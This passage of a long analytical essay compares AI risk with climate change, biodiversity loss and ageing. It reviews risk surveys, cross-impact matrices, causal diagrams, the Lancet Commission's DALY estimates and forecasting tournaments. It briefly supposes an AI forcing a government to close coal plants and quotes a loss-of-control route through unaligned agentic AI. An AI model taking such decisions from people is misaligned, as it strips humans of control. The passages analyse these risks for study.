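Lowering atmospheric carbon dioxide from 430 to 350 parts per million would require removing at least 620 billion tonnes. At 10 billion tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of what global energy use now emits, this would take more than 60 years after net emissions from other sources reached zero. It would take even longer because the oceans would release some of the carbon dioxide they have absorbed. AI might invent faster methods, but they would still need energy, equipment and land. Spraying reflective particles would cool the planet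 much sooner, but temperatures would rise rapidly if the spraying suddenly stopped.

Politics is a further obstacle. An AI system that only gives advice can't make a government close its coal plants. If a system could force the government to close them, it would have taken a major decision away from humans, one of the outcomes AI safety researchers try to prevent. Short of force, AI could help governments negotiate and check that others keep their promises, but how much that would achieve depends on whether the governments want an agreement.

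AI could help protect habitats, but it could not bring back most species that had already died out. It could help more with population decline, because it could replace missing workers and researchers even if birth rates stayed the same.

Advanced AI could also create new dangers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if a century of technological progress took place in a decade. The last century's inventions included the atomic bomb as well as penicillin. If AI brought forward the next century's weapons along with its medicines, humanity would have to face other dangerous transitions in quick succession, rather than avoiding them by developing AI early.

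The danger may start before superintelligence. *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) argues that AI only as good as human experts could overwhelm existing institutions by changing the economy too fast. Those weakened institutions would then have to deal with whatever more capable systems did later. For all these reasons, AI would probably remove only part of the background risk, and in the first years it could add to it.

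### Who bears the risk of haste and delay

If advanced AI would lead to cures, delaying its launch would do the most harm to people who are old or seriously ill. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off strengthens the case for an earlier launch. Young and healthy people have more to lose from a failed launch and more time to wait for a safer one. As populations age, more voters will have a personal reason to prefer an early launch, although many of them also care about their grandchildren. Future generations, who have no vote, would never exist if AI caused human extinction.

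The argument about the worst-off depends on the benefits reaching them. Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, although effective drugs have existed for decades. Bostrom says his paper does not cover which countries and people would benefit most. Low-income countries would also suffer most from climate damage during a delay, but that is a reason not to delay only if AI would have protected them.

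A government's best launch date may also differ from humanity's. A government that fears defeat by a rival may put its own yearly risk at 1% when humanity's is 0.1%. By the earlier table, it would launch once AI risk fell below about 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was below 1%. A safety improvement that cut AI risk from 12% to 8% could therefore lead that government to launch decades too early.

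## Mapping links by expert judgement and causal diagrams

The case for hurrying or delaying AI depends partly on links that nobody has measured, such as whether climate damage makes AI more dangerous. Researchers mainly use four methods to map such links.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Opinions of hundreds of people | Respondents name the causes or consequences of a few risks | A map of the links named most often | Familiar links get the most votes |
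| Cross-impact matrix | A short list of items and a panel | The panel scores the effect of each item on every other | A ranking by direct and indirect influence | One changed score can alter the ranking |
| Causal loop diagram | Published studies or expert accounts | Researchers draw arrows and look for feedback loops | A diagram of what drives what | Weak and strong arrows look alike |
| Scenario exercise | Trends, surveys and workshops | A team combines assumptions into a few stories | Contrasting futures | A detailed story seems more likely than it is |

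### Surveys of perceived links

For its first *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations (2024) surveyed 1,111 people in 136 countries between February and May 2024. The respondents included 436 risk experts and academics, 387 people from civil society organisations, 106 from companies, 86 UN staff and 83 government representatives. About 46% were from Europe and North America, and only 7% from Central and Southern Asia, where about a quarter of the world's people live.

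The UN and its partners chose 28 risks from more than 100 they had found in earlier reports. Respondents rated each risk from 1 to 7 for how likely it was to harm much of humanity by 2050 and how severe the harm would be, and the UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. Inaction on climate change came first with 37.2, biodiversity decline sixth with 34.6, and AI and other frontier technologies 17th with 31.0. Many of the scores are so close that a one-point change would have moved AI up to about 13th or down to about 21st.

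To find links, the UN gave each respondent five of the 28 risks at random. For each one, the respondent named the risk most likely to cause it, the risk most likely to worsen its impact and the risk most likely to result from it. Geopolitical tensions were the most connected risk, and their link with large-scale war was the strongest.

Respondents also rated how well multilateral institutions could identify each of their five risks in advance, make it less likely and limit the damage. These ratings averaged 4.1 out of 7 for AI, 4.4 for biodiversity decline and 4.8 for climate inaction, the highest for any risk. The UN counted AI and biodiversity decline among 11 "global vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered important and thought institutions were poorly prepared for.

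The World Economic Forum runs a similar survey every year. For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), it collected 1,302 usable responses in August and September 2025. The 934 people who answered the question about links each saw ten random risks and, for each, could choose up to five other risks it was likely to trigger. The report's map omits links named by fewer than 25% of respondents.

| | UN, first survey | World Economic Forum, 2026 |
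|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 28 | 33 |
| Most connected risk | Geopolitical tensions | Inequality |
| AI | 17th in importance | 30th in severity over two years, 5th over ten |
| Biodiversity loss | 6th in importance | 26th over two years, 2nd over ten |
| Ageing or population size | Not listed | Not listed |

Neither organisation listed demographic change, so no respondent could link it to AI. The closest items are mass movement of people in the UN survey and labour shortages in the Forum's. Labour shortages ranked 29th over two years and 32nd over ten. The UN mentions population growth only in its definition of natural resource shortages.

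Both surveys measure which links officials, researchers and executives perceive. Their perceptions matter because such people set priorities. But even a large number of respondents can all be wrong about a cause if they have read the same news.

The design of the questions also limits what the maps can show. The UN survey let each respondent name only one cause of a risk, so if everyone thought AI was the second most likely cause, AI would get no votes. The Forum's question avoids this problem but covers only triggering, one of the six ways one risk can affect another. Neither organisation asked whether one risk might reduce another, so both maps show only harmful links.

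The wording of the list also matters, because respondents who read the UN's definitions may partly have repeated them. The definition of mass movement of people names war, climate change and natural disasters among its causes, and the definition of negative outcomes from AI includes inequality, conflicts and misinformation. The length of the list can also affect which risk looks most connected. The UN has a single item for geopolitical tensions, while the Forum separates economic confrontation from armed conflict, which could split the votes.

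A link on such a map means little without the number of people who named it. Respondents to the UN's second survey, in 2026, identified 705 connections, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026). The survey's 28 risks allow only 756 one-way links (28 × 27), so respondents named about 93% of them.

### A worked cross-impact matrix

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in the 1960s to help forecasters consider how events affect one another. Unlike most survey respondents, a panel using this method has to score every pair, including pairs that nobody would have thought to mention. The matrix below uses invented scores from 0 (no effect) to 3 (strong effect), and each row shows how much that item affects the others.

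| Effect of | on AI deployment | on climate stress | on ageing | on response capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI deployment | – | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Climate stress | 1 | – | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Ageing | 2 | 0 | – | 1 | 3 |
| Response capacity | 1 | 2 | 0 | – | 3 |

Judged by direct effects, ageing is joint last. But it could also act through other items, for example by leading companies and governments to use more AI, which then affects response capacity. Squaring the matrix, a step popularised by the French forecaster Michel Godet, adds up all such two-step routes. The scores along each route are multiplied together:

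ageing → AI deployment → response capacity = 2 × 3 = 6

ageing → climate stress → response capacity = 0 × 3 = 0

The two-step effect of ageing on response capacity is therefore 6, compared with a direct score of 1. Repeating this calculation for every pair gives the squared matrix. The numbers in brackets are scores for loops, in which an effect returns to the item where it began, and the totals exclude them.

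| Two-step effect of | on AI deployment | on climate stress | on ageing | on response capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI deployment | (4) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Climate stress | 3 | (7) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Ageing | 1 | 4 | (0) | 6 | 11 |
| Response capacity | 2 | 1 | 0 | (9) | 3 |

Ageing is now first. Suppose one panel member points out that the best evidence on ageing and automation concerns factory robots, and persuades the others to lower the effect of ageing on AI deployment from 2 to 1. This one-point change in a single cell lowers the total for ageing from 11 to 7 and moves AI deployment into first place with 9.

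The ranking also depends on the convention used. With the original scores, counting the loops would give AI deployment and climate stress 13 each, response capacity 12 and ageing 11, putting ageing last. Two analysts could therefore produce opposite rankings even if the panel agreed on every score.

Even with the lower score, ageing has a larger effect on response capacity through AI (3) than directly (1), so this result is more robust. A panel could reasonably investigate that route while ignoring the ranking.

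Scores from 0 to 3 also don't show the direction of each effect. AI might weaken response capacity by spreading disinformation, or strengthen it by helping officials spot an outbreak early. Ageing's indirect effect through AI would be harmful in the first case and beneficial in the second, but the matrix shows a 6 either way. Adding plus and minus signs solves this only if the panel knows which sign is right. Multiplying the scores also treats a "strong" effect as exactly three times a "weak" one, although the panel probably meant only that it was stronger.

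### Causal loop diagrams

Each arrow in a causal loop diagram has a sign. The sign is plus if the two quantities move in the same direction, as when worse hunger leads to more conflict, and minus if they move in opposite directions, as when more conflict leads to less food production. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, reinforces a change, while a loop with an odd number counteracts, or balances, it. If hunger causes conflict, which reduces food production and so causes more hunger, the loop has two minus signs and is reinforcing. If hunger brings in food aid, which reduces hunger, the loop has one minus sign and is balancing.

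Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021) drew a causal diagram of climate change, food insecurity and societal collapse in *Re-framing the threat of global warming*. They based its arrows on causal links from published empirical studies, not on a vote or a workshop. In the main chain, climate change lowers food production, which leads to hunger, and hunger leads to conflict, migration and death. Some of these effects can reduce food production further, creating a feedback loop.

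The big advantage of this approach over a survey is that a reader who doubts an arrow can look up the study behind it. This is useful when a link is disputed, as it is between drought and the Syrian civil war. In 2015 Colin Kelley and colleagues argued that a severe drought, made more likely by climate change, drove farming families into Syrian cities and contributed to the unrest that began in 2011. In 2017 Jan Selby and colleagues disputed both the scale of that migration and its role in the war. A diagram that cited only the earlier paper would make the link look more certain than it is.

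A chain of arrows can be poorly supported even when there is good evidence for each arrow. One study might find that drought caused hunger in one country, and another that hunger led to riots in a different country with a weaker government. Joining the two produces a route that may never have occurred anywhere. Researchers who search for studies of hunger and collapse are also more likely to find cases where collapse followed than the many food shortages that societies came through intact. Like the polycrisis loops of Lawrence and colleagues, the loops in the diagram are drawn without showing how strong they are.

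To add AI to the diagram, researchers would have to choose a specific quantity that can rise or fall, such as the share of food-aid decisions that governments leave to software, because arrows connect quantities of this kind. They would also need separate arrows for effects in opposite directions. For example, AI could reduce hunger by improving crop forecasts, but AI-made rumours about shortages could set off panic buying.

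Each arrow would then need its own evidence. As a starting point, Chin maps six catastrophic AI risks step by step, from a hazard through an event to the harm. For a biological attack, the hazard is an AI model that can help make a pathogen, the event is the pathogen's release and the harm is mass death. Chin also separates direct effects from later ones. For example, automation could cause mass unemployment, which could then cause political instability. These flowcharts illustrate example scenarios, so they can help identify possible arrows, but most would not yet meet a rule that every arrow needs an empirical study.

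The arrows leading back to AI would be the hardest to support, because the evidence that hunger, conflict or migration changes how people build or use AI is mostly conjecture. Without such effects, AI is not part of any feedback loop in the diagram. Researchers could still draw these arrows as dotted lines, so that readers don't mistake them for findings. They would also have to note the date of the evidence, because a 2021 study of how an aid agency used software may no longer apply to current systems, while a study of drought and wheat from the same year probably does.

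### The UN's four futures

Scenario writers turn a set of links between risks into a story. The UN began with four general levels of international cooperation, then used the links from its survey to work out how one risk might spread to others. It added disruptive events and figures from a computer model of 188 countries, and asked experts to comment. The published scenarios are summaries that leave out the model results.

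| Future | Cooperation | Opening crisis | What happens to AI and nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Collapsing | Ice shelves collapse and natural hazards multiply | Richer countries use AI and satellites to protect themselves; ecosystems are lost |
| Status quo | Unchanged | A fake video shows a country preparing to attack an ally | An AI arms race increases fossil fuel use, mining and electronic waste |
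| Progress | Improved | A new pandemic | Countries share data and govern AI better, though rules still lag; pollution falls |
| Breakthrough | Strong | A worldwide cyber failure, resolved within hours | Countries adopt AI safely; ecosystems recover |

Demographic change plays a minor role. It limits who benefits from new medical technology in the progress scenario, and some regions still struggle with ageing in the breakthrough scenario.

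The scenarios make some links easier to understand, especially how distrust leads to an AI race and then to environmental damage in the status quo scenario. They are less useful for testing whether the links are real, because almost everything improves as cooperation does. The UN included no scenario in which strong cooperation spreads a dangerous AI system quickly around the world, or in which rivalry leads governments to develop clean energy faster. Each scenario also starts with a different crisis, so readers can't tell how much of the difference in outcomes comes from cooperation rather than the crisis. A better exercise would put the same pandemic into all four scenarios. The UN does state that its scenarios are not predictions.

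### ASRA's approach to systemic risk

The Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment (ASRA), a network of experts from different fields, objects to studying one harm to one organisation at a time. Its *Facing Global Risks with Honest Hope* (2024) defines systemic risk as the potential for multiple, connected and increasingly severe harms to human and natural systems, which may be abrupt and long-lasting. A conventional assessor might estimate the chance of drought in one grain-growing region and the resulting losses. An assessor following ASRA's approach would also ask whether harvests could fail in other regions in the same year, who would go hungry and how governments might respond.

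ASRA wants assessors to use several kinds of evidence, including traditional knowledge and statistics, to be open about uncertainty, and to involve the people at risk. It also calls for justice and respect for non-human life, so it would count the loss of a species as a harm even if no person suffered. Its recommendations include giving leaders a clear mandate to deal with systemic risk, sharing data between companies and governments, and raising funding sharply.

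Involving more people could correct a weakness of the two surveys, whose respondents are mostly professionals. A farmer who has lost a river to a mine may know about a link that those respondents would not name. But ASRA's principles don't include a procedure for deciding whether a link exists, for example when local testimony and satellite data disagree, and ASRA calls for new methods and tools.

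ASRA also argues that today's crises have a common origin in the "Great Acceleration", the rapid growth of industry, technology and resource use since the middle of the twentieth century. This is plausible for climate change and biodiversity loss, but it needs care as a general explanation, because almost any two things that have grown since 1950 will correlate. ASRA mentions AI as a technology that could worsen existing risks or start new ones, but tracing AI risk to the same origin would take a more specific argument.

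### Ways to test a map

When the UN repeated its survey with about 1,300 people between February and April 2026, some rankings changed considerably. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that large-scale war rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk to occur, while biodiversity decline fell 17. AI ranked 24th of 28 for preparedness, compared with about 21st in the first survey.

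Species did not become much safer in the two years between the surveys. According to allAfrica, the UN cautioned that the environmental risks lower on the list had become less visible, not less dangerous. Some of the change may also come from differences in who answered, since the UN says the second survey covered 155 countries. A ranking that changes this much with the news is a poor guide to slow risks, whose causes change little between surveys.

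Both times, the strongest link was between geopolitical tensions and large-scale war. This consistency is reassuring but not very informative, because few people would expect a large war without tensions beforehand. A surprising link that kept the same rank across several surveys would be better evidence, though people can repeat a mistake consistently. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) quotes the UN's statement that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk".

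Researchers can also compare a map with a later crisis. The Forum's survey published in January 2020, just as COVID-19 began to spread, ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and left them out of the ten most likely risks. The ranking did poorly, but this is little evidence about whether the links were accurate. To test the links, researchers would have to list the consequences that respondents had expected from a pandemic and check them against what followed, such as school closures, supply shortages and rising government debt.

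Such a test has to count false alarms as well as successes. The UN's 705 connections include nearly every possible pair, so they would appear to predict nearly any chain of events. Suppose a map of the Forum's 33 risks shows 100 of the 1,056 possible one-way links, and a later crisis reveals ten links. A random choice of 100 links would include about one of those ten, so a map that included six would have done well.

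Agreement between the two surveys is weaker evidence because they were not independent. The UN reviewed dozens of existing risk reports to build its list and thanked the Forum and the Global Challenges Foundation for taking part in its consultations. Their results still differ on which risk is most connected. Opinions also varied by region within the first UN survey, where AI was among the top ten risks only in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia.

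An easy check would be to have two panels fill in the same cross-impact matrix without seeing each other's scores, then compare individual cells as well as overall rankings. If one panel scored the effect of climate stress on AI deployment as 0 and the other as 3, averaging them to 1.5 would hide the most useful result, which is that nobody knows how large the effect is. The panels could then explain their scores and say what evidence would change them.

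Links between AI and the slower risks are the hardest to test in any of these ways, because advanced AI has played a part in few past crises. Panels could write down now what they expect AI to do in the next major drought or pandemic, including where they expect it to help, and later compare their answers with what happened.

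## Putting different risks on one scale

Maps of links between risks don't show how large each risk is. To compare sizes, researchers need a common unit. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health chose years of healthy life. The medical journal *The Lancet* announced the Commission in December 2022, and the Commission presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. Its co-chairs are Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund.

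Their unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × its severity)

Severity runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who dies at 50 and could have expected to reach 88 loses 38 DALYs. Someone who lives for 20 years with a condition of severity 0.2 loses 4 DALYs. The world currently loses about 2.8 billion DALYs a year.

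### How the Commission chose 17 threats

The Commission reviewed hundreds of threats, using data from 204 countries and territories. HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* gives three criteria for calling a threat catastrophic: it could cost at least a billion DALYs by 2100, there are enough data to model it, and governments have real scope to reduce it. A billion DALYs over 75 years is about 13 million a year, or 0.5% of what the world loses now. Business Today's *Humanity's 2100 survival warning* lists all 17 threats, which fall into five rough groups:

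- **Technology and war:** malicious use of AI, nuclear conflict, conventional conflict.
- **Environment:** climate change, air pollution.
- **Illness and ageing:** naturally occurring pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, high blood pressure, poor mental health, childhood malnutrition, unhealthy ageing.
- **Weight and habits:** obesity, smoking, high alcohol use.
- **Social conditions:** income inequality, low educational attainment, declining development assistance for health.

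The Commission left out coronary heart disease and several cancers because they already receive a lot of attention and money, according to Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026). It did include high blood pressure, which kills people largely through heart disease and strokes. It excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes because they failed its tests of probability and scope for intervention. Low probability must have mattered most for asteroids, since NASA showed in 2022 that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's orbit. The Commission also judged it too early to include mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), according to *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast summary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

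AI fits the second criterion badly because there has been no global AI catastrophe to collect data on. Infobae explains that AI and nuclear war are on the list because they could cause human extinction. They form the top level of what the Commission calls a pyramid of threats. The other 15 threats on the list are on the level below, and lesser causes of poor health are at the bottom.

### Better and worse futures

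For each threat, the Commission modelled a plausible better future and a plausible worse one. Its measure is the gap between them from 2025 to 2100, as World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains:

avoidable loss = expected DALYs in the worse future − expected DALYs in the better future

The table combines figures from Infobae and Correio do Estado's *Especialistas identificam 17 ameaças catastróficas à saúde humana*.

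| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100, billion DALYs |
|---|---|
| Obesity | up to 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |
| Declining health aid | up to 1.5 |

The Commission says this is not a ranking. Each figure measures the gap between two possible futures, so it depends heavily on which futures are chosen. For climate change, the better future has about 1.8°C of warming and the worse one 4.4°C. These match the central estimates of the UN's climate science panel for low and very high emissions. In late 2025, however, the UN Environment Programme expected current policies to lead to about 2.8°C. If harm rose in proportion to warming, the gap between 1.8°C and 2.8°C would be about 0.7 billion DALYs, too small for climate change to be on the list.

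The climate figure may also be too low. It covers causes such as extreme heat and air pollution, but the Commission could not fully count drought, water shortages, crop losses or displacement. It also leaves out losses after 2100. The 1.89 billion DALYs average about 25 million a year, and if losses continued at that rate for another 200 years, they would add 5 billion more. Stopping at 2100 makes less difference to the smoking figure, because most of the benefits of a fall in smoking come within a few decades.

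Counting only avoidable harm can also make an irreversible risk look smaller as it gets worse. In an invented example, governments could prevent 4 billion DALYs by acting today, but only 2 billion by acting in twenty years, because the rest would by then be unavoidable. After twenty years of inaction, the threat's score would have halved even though the outlook had worsened. The measure is useful for finding where policy can still help, but it is a poor guide to how much danger has already built up, which matters most for slow risks.

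### Where the AI figure comes from

The Commission uses "malicious use" more broadly than the phrase suggests. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes a passage in the report that includes "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". The other routes to harm include AI-designed biological weapons and attacks on hospitals and banks. In Kasirzadeh's terms, these are mostly decisive risks, so the Commission lists AI mainly as a sudden danger.

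The World Health Summit calls the measure "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs. "Expected" suggests that researchers weighted each harm by its probability, and the size of the AI figure supports this reading. If AI killed all 8.2 billion people alive in 2025 and each lost 50 years of healthy life, the total would be 410 billion DALYs, about 40 times the Commission's figure. The nuclear estimate is also far below the possible death toll. Correio do Estado reports that prevention could save about 133 million lives, whereas a 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

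The Commission had no past cases to work from, so it turned to experts and to superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. In the forecasts it cites, AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI will cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance. The report acknowledges a "wide divergence" between forecasters, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*.

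Both numbers match the median forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams, where they tried to persuade one another. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' forecasts on AI closer. The median forecast for human extinction caused by AI was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

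The choice between these groups greatly affects the expected loss. The calculation below is an illustration, not the Commission's method. It again assumes that each death means 50 lost years, and that an AI catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of humanity.

| Forecasts from | Chance of catastrophe, including extinction | Chance of extinction | Expected loss, billion DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
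| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 16.0 |
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% | 2.3 |

The experts' forecasts imply a loss seven times as large as the superforecasters'. In both cases, more than two thirds of the loss comes from extinction, the outcome that forecasters know least about. Without extinction, the superforecasters' figure would drop to about 0.9 billion, just below the Commission's threshold of a billion. Only the avoidable part of a loss counts, so estimating it also means guessing how much good policy could reduce the danger, and there is no history to base that on either.

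The tournament took place just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its participants underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In a 2025 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The experts forecast AI progress somewhat better than the superforecasters, but this gives little reason to trust them more about catastrophe, because the follow-up found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and how much long-term danger they expected.

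A forecast about obesity can also be wrong, but it draws on decades of records on weight and illness in every region. CNN describes the AI estimate as theoretical because it lacks such evidence. Listing 10.4 beside 23.1 in one column hides this difference. Giving a range for each estimate would show it, and the range for AI would probably span most of the values in the column.

### Why the totals can't be added

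The seven figures in the Commission's table add up to about 76 billion DALYs, but preventing all seven threats would probably save far fewer, because several of them harm the same people. Suppose 100 people die of strokes that required both obesity and high blood pressure. Preventing either condition would have saved all 100, so all 100 deaths are counted under each, but preventing both would still save only 100 people. Low education and income inequality probably overlap even more, since both affect health partly through diet and smoking.

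AI and nuclear war overlap in a different way. In the passages that Common Dreams quotes, the Commission lists "AI deployment of nuclear weapons" as one way a nuclear conflict could start. Such a war belongs to both categories, so adding 10.4 to 9.35 might count it twice. Extinction also complicates the sum, because nobody would lose healthy years to obesity in 2080 if humanity died out in 2050.

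The Commission warns that the threats can amplify one another and should not be treated separately, according to Gândul's *O echipă de cercetători internaționali avertizează că războiul nuclear și Inteligența Artificială*. Infobae gives the example of a climate crisis or a recession making malnutrition worse. The report also discusses trust and seven other factors that influence how well societies respond, including global leadership and resilient food systems. But the published measure compares two futures for one threat at a time, so it includes an interaction only if the modellers built it into those futures. They could not fully count the crop losses that connect climate change with malnutrition.

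### What separate forecasts leave out

Even perfect forecasts of individual risks wouldn't show how the risks interact. When two catastrophes each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of both is 1% if they are independent, but it can be anywhere from 0%, if one rules out the other, to 10%, if they always happen together.

| Chance of both | Chance of at least one | Chance of the second if the first happens |
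|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 1% (independent) | 19% | 10% |
| 5% | 15% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% |

For any two risks with chances a and b, the chance of both must lie between these limits:

the larger of 0 and (a + b − 1) ≤ chance of both ≤ the smaller of a and b

In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median forecasts were an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe and a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe. Given those figures, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0% to 8%, and the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 12% to 20%. Someone who assumed the two risks were independent would put the chance of at least one at 19%, but would have no evidence for that assumption.

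One extra question can fill the gap. If forecasters also estimate the chance of at least one of the two catastrophes, the joint chance follows:

chance of both = chance of A + chance of B − chance of at least one

The tournament did ask for the total chance of a catastrophe from any cause, and the median answers were 20% from experts and 9% from superforecasters. Researchers can't use these figures in the formula, because they also cover pandemics and other dangers, and because the medians for different questions may come from different people. They would need each person's own answers about the same two risks.

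### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event, assuming another has happened. In a survey that ran from December 2024 to February 2025, 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biosecurity gave the Forecasting Research Institute such forecasts, according to TIME. Their average estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of experts on a difficult test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Over ten years, the chance of such a pandemic would be 3% at the lower yearly risk and 14% at the higher one.

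The two answers also reveal something that respondents weren't directly asked in either question. The overall risk has to be an average of the risk with such AI and the risk without it:

overall risk = chance of the condition × risk with it + chance of no condition × risk without it

A forecaster who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI passes the test, can consistently give AI at most a 20% chance of passing, even if the risk without such AI is zero. Most respondents did expect AI to pass only after 2030. But in April 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, reported that leading systems already did better on the test than virologists with doctorates. Respondents who believed their own conditional forecasts should then have raised their estimate of the overall risk about fivefold. However, people who were so wrong about the date may also be wrong about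 the danger, and an AI that does well on a test may not be able to help someone succeed in a laboratory.

Neither this survey nor the 2022 tournament included a question on how the risk from AI would change with the climate. A useful question would need a precise condition, because warming is gradual. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if warming passes 2.5°C by 2070, and the chance if it doesn't.

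Suppose the forecasters put the chance of warming beyond that level at 30%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6% with that warming and 4.6% without it. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe is then 5%, and the chance of both is 1.8%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1.5%, so the forecasters evidently think the risks are positively correlated.

They may not think that warming makes AI more dangerous, however. A shared cause could produce exactly these answers:

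| | Chance of this boom | Chance of passing 2.5°C | Chance of an AI catastrophe, at any temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI boom | 50% | 40% | 8% |
| Small AI boom | 50% | 20% | 2% |

In this invented case, a large boom raises both emissions and AI risk, and temperature has no effect on AI. But two thirds of the hot futures have a large boom, so learning that the world is hot should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters could distinguish this shared cause from other explanations by giving separate estimates for large and small booms. If their estimates still rose with temperature for booms of the same size, that would show they thought something besides the boom linked the two risks.

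They would also have to estimate the harm from each catastrophe alone and from the two together, since even independent risks can interact.

A forecast about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so conditional questions about the next few years would be more useful at first. Researchers could ask, for example, whether a government hit by a major flood in 2027 is more likely to let software decide who gets aid. They could score such a forecast only for places where the flood happens, but with hundreds of regions, some floods would be almost certain. The results would show whether forecasters understand one step in how climate damage could lead to hasty use of AI.

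### What DALYs leave out

DALYs come from public health, where they are mainly used to compare illnesses that affect people already alive. They work less well for measuring human extinction. Again assuming 50 lost years per death, killing 99% of the world's population would cause a loss of about 406 billion DALYs and killing everyone 410 billion, so extinction counts as only 1% worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between those two outcomes is far greater than the difference between peace and the death of 99%, because only extinction rules out all later generations.

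Some philosophers disagree and think that failing to create happy people harms nobody. Anyone who measures harm in DALYs adopts their position by default, because a person who is never born can't lose healthy years. The Commission partly makes up for this by placing threats that could cause extinction on a separate level, though this doesn't measure how much more an extinction would matter.

DALYs also barely reflect population decline through low birth rates. If a country's population falls by a tenth while its mix of ages and rates of illness stay the same, it loses a tenth fewer healthy years, so the decline even looks like an improvement. Ageing does raise DALYs, because older people are ill more often, but a shortage of workers counts only if it leads to worse health.

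This may help explain why the Commission's list changed. In December 2022, IHME (2022) named "demographic changes and inverted population pyramids" among the threats to examine. An inverted pyramid is an age structure with more old people than young. Down To Earth's *Lancet Commission will look at factors that will impact population health* reported the same plan and listed other threats, such as weakening international cooperation and the erosion of women's reproductive rights. The final list instead has unhealthy ageing, which is about how ill people are in old age. The list is not good evidence for or against a shrinking population being a catastrophic threat, because the unit could hardly have shown it.

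Loss of political control poses a similar problem. A permanent dictatorship could provide excellent hospitals, and people could stay healthy through the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Neither outcome would add many DALYs, although both are among the main reasons for calling AI an existential risk. This scale is therefore least able to capture the slow AI dangers that most resemble climate change.

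DALYs count harm to nature only through its effects on people. In the 1990s a painkiller for cattle poisoned most of India's vultures, which had disposed of dead livestock. Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan estimated in the *American Economic Review* in 2024 that losing the birds led to about half a million extra human deaths between 2000 and 2005, as carcasses polluted water and stray dogs spread rabies. DALYs would include those deaths but not the loss of the vultures themselves, and they would leave out the loss of any species whose disappearance made nobody ill. Biodiversity loss is not among the 17 threats, though some of its harm may appear under malnutrition or pandemics, where it can't be separated from other causes.

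### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2024, the research organisation RAND published an assessment of global catastrophic risk for the US Department of Homeland Security, required by a 2022 law. It covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid and severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND judged the likelihood and consequences of each from published research. It discussed damage to societies and ecosystems as well as deaths, but did not convert them to a single unit.

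RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk had been growing and would probably grow further over the following decade, because of the four hazards that depend on human activity. It also said AI could amplify nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. This comes closer than the Commission's figures to describing how risks interact, but RAND did not estimate by how much AI would amplify them. Its six hazards did not include biodiversity loss or population change.

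The two projects also differed on rare natural disasters. RAND included asteroids and supervolcanoes because the law covered catastrophes of that size, while the Commission excluded them because it was looking for large, preventable losses of health. Obesity has the highest of the Commission's reported figures, but RAND left it out because it harms people individually and does not threaten civilisation.

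RAND's approach makes hazards harder to compare. It can show that both AI and climate change could disrupt societies, but not whether halving one danger would do more good than halving the other. Officials have to decide how to weigh a million deaths against the loss of a rainforest or of self-government. DALYs let them skip that decision only because the unit gives forests and self-government no weight beyond their effects on human health.

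## Whether treating the risks together improves decisions

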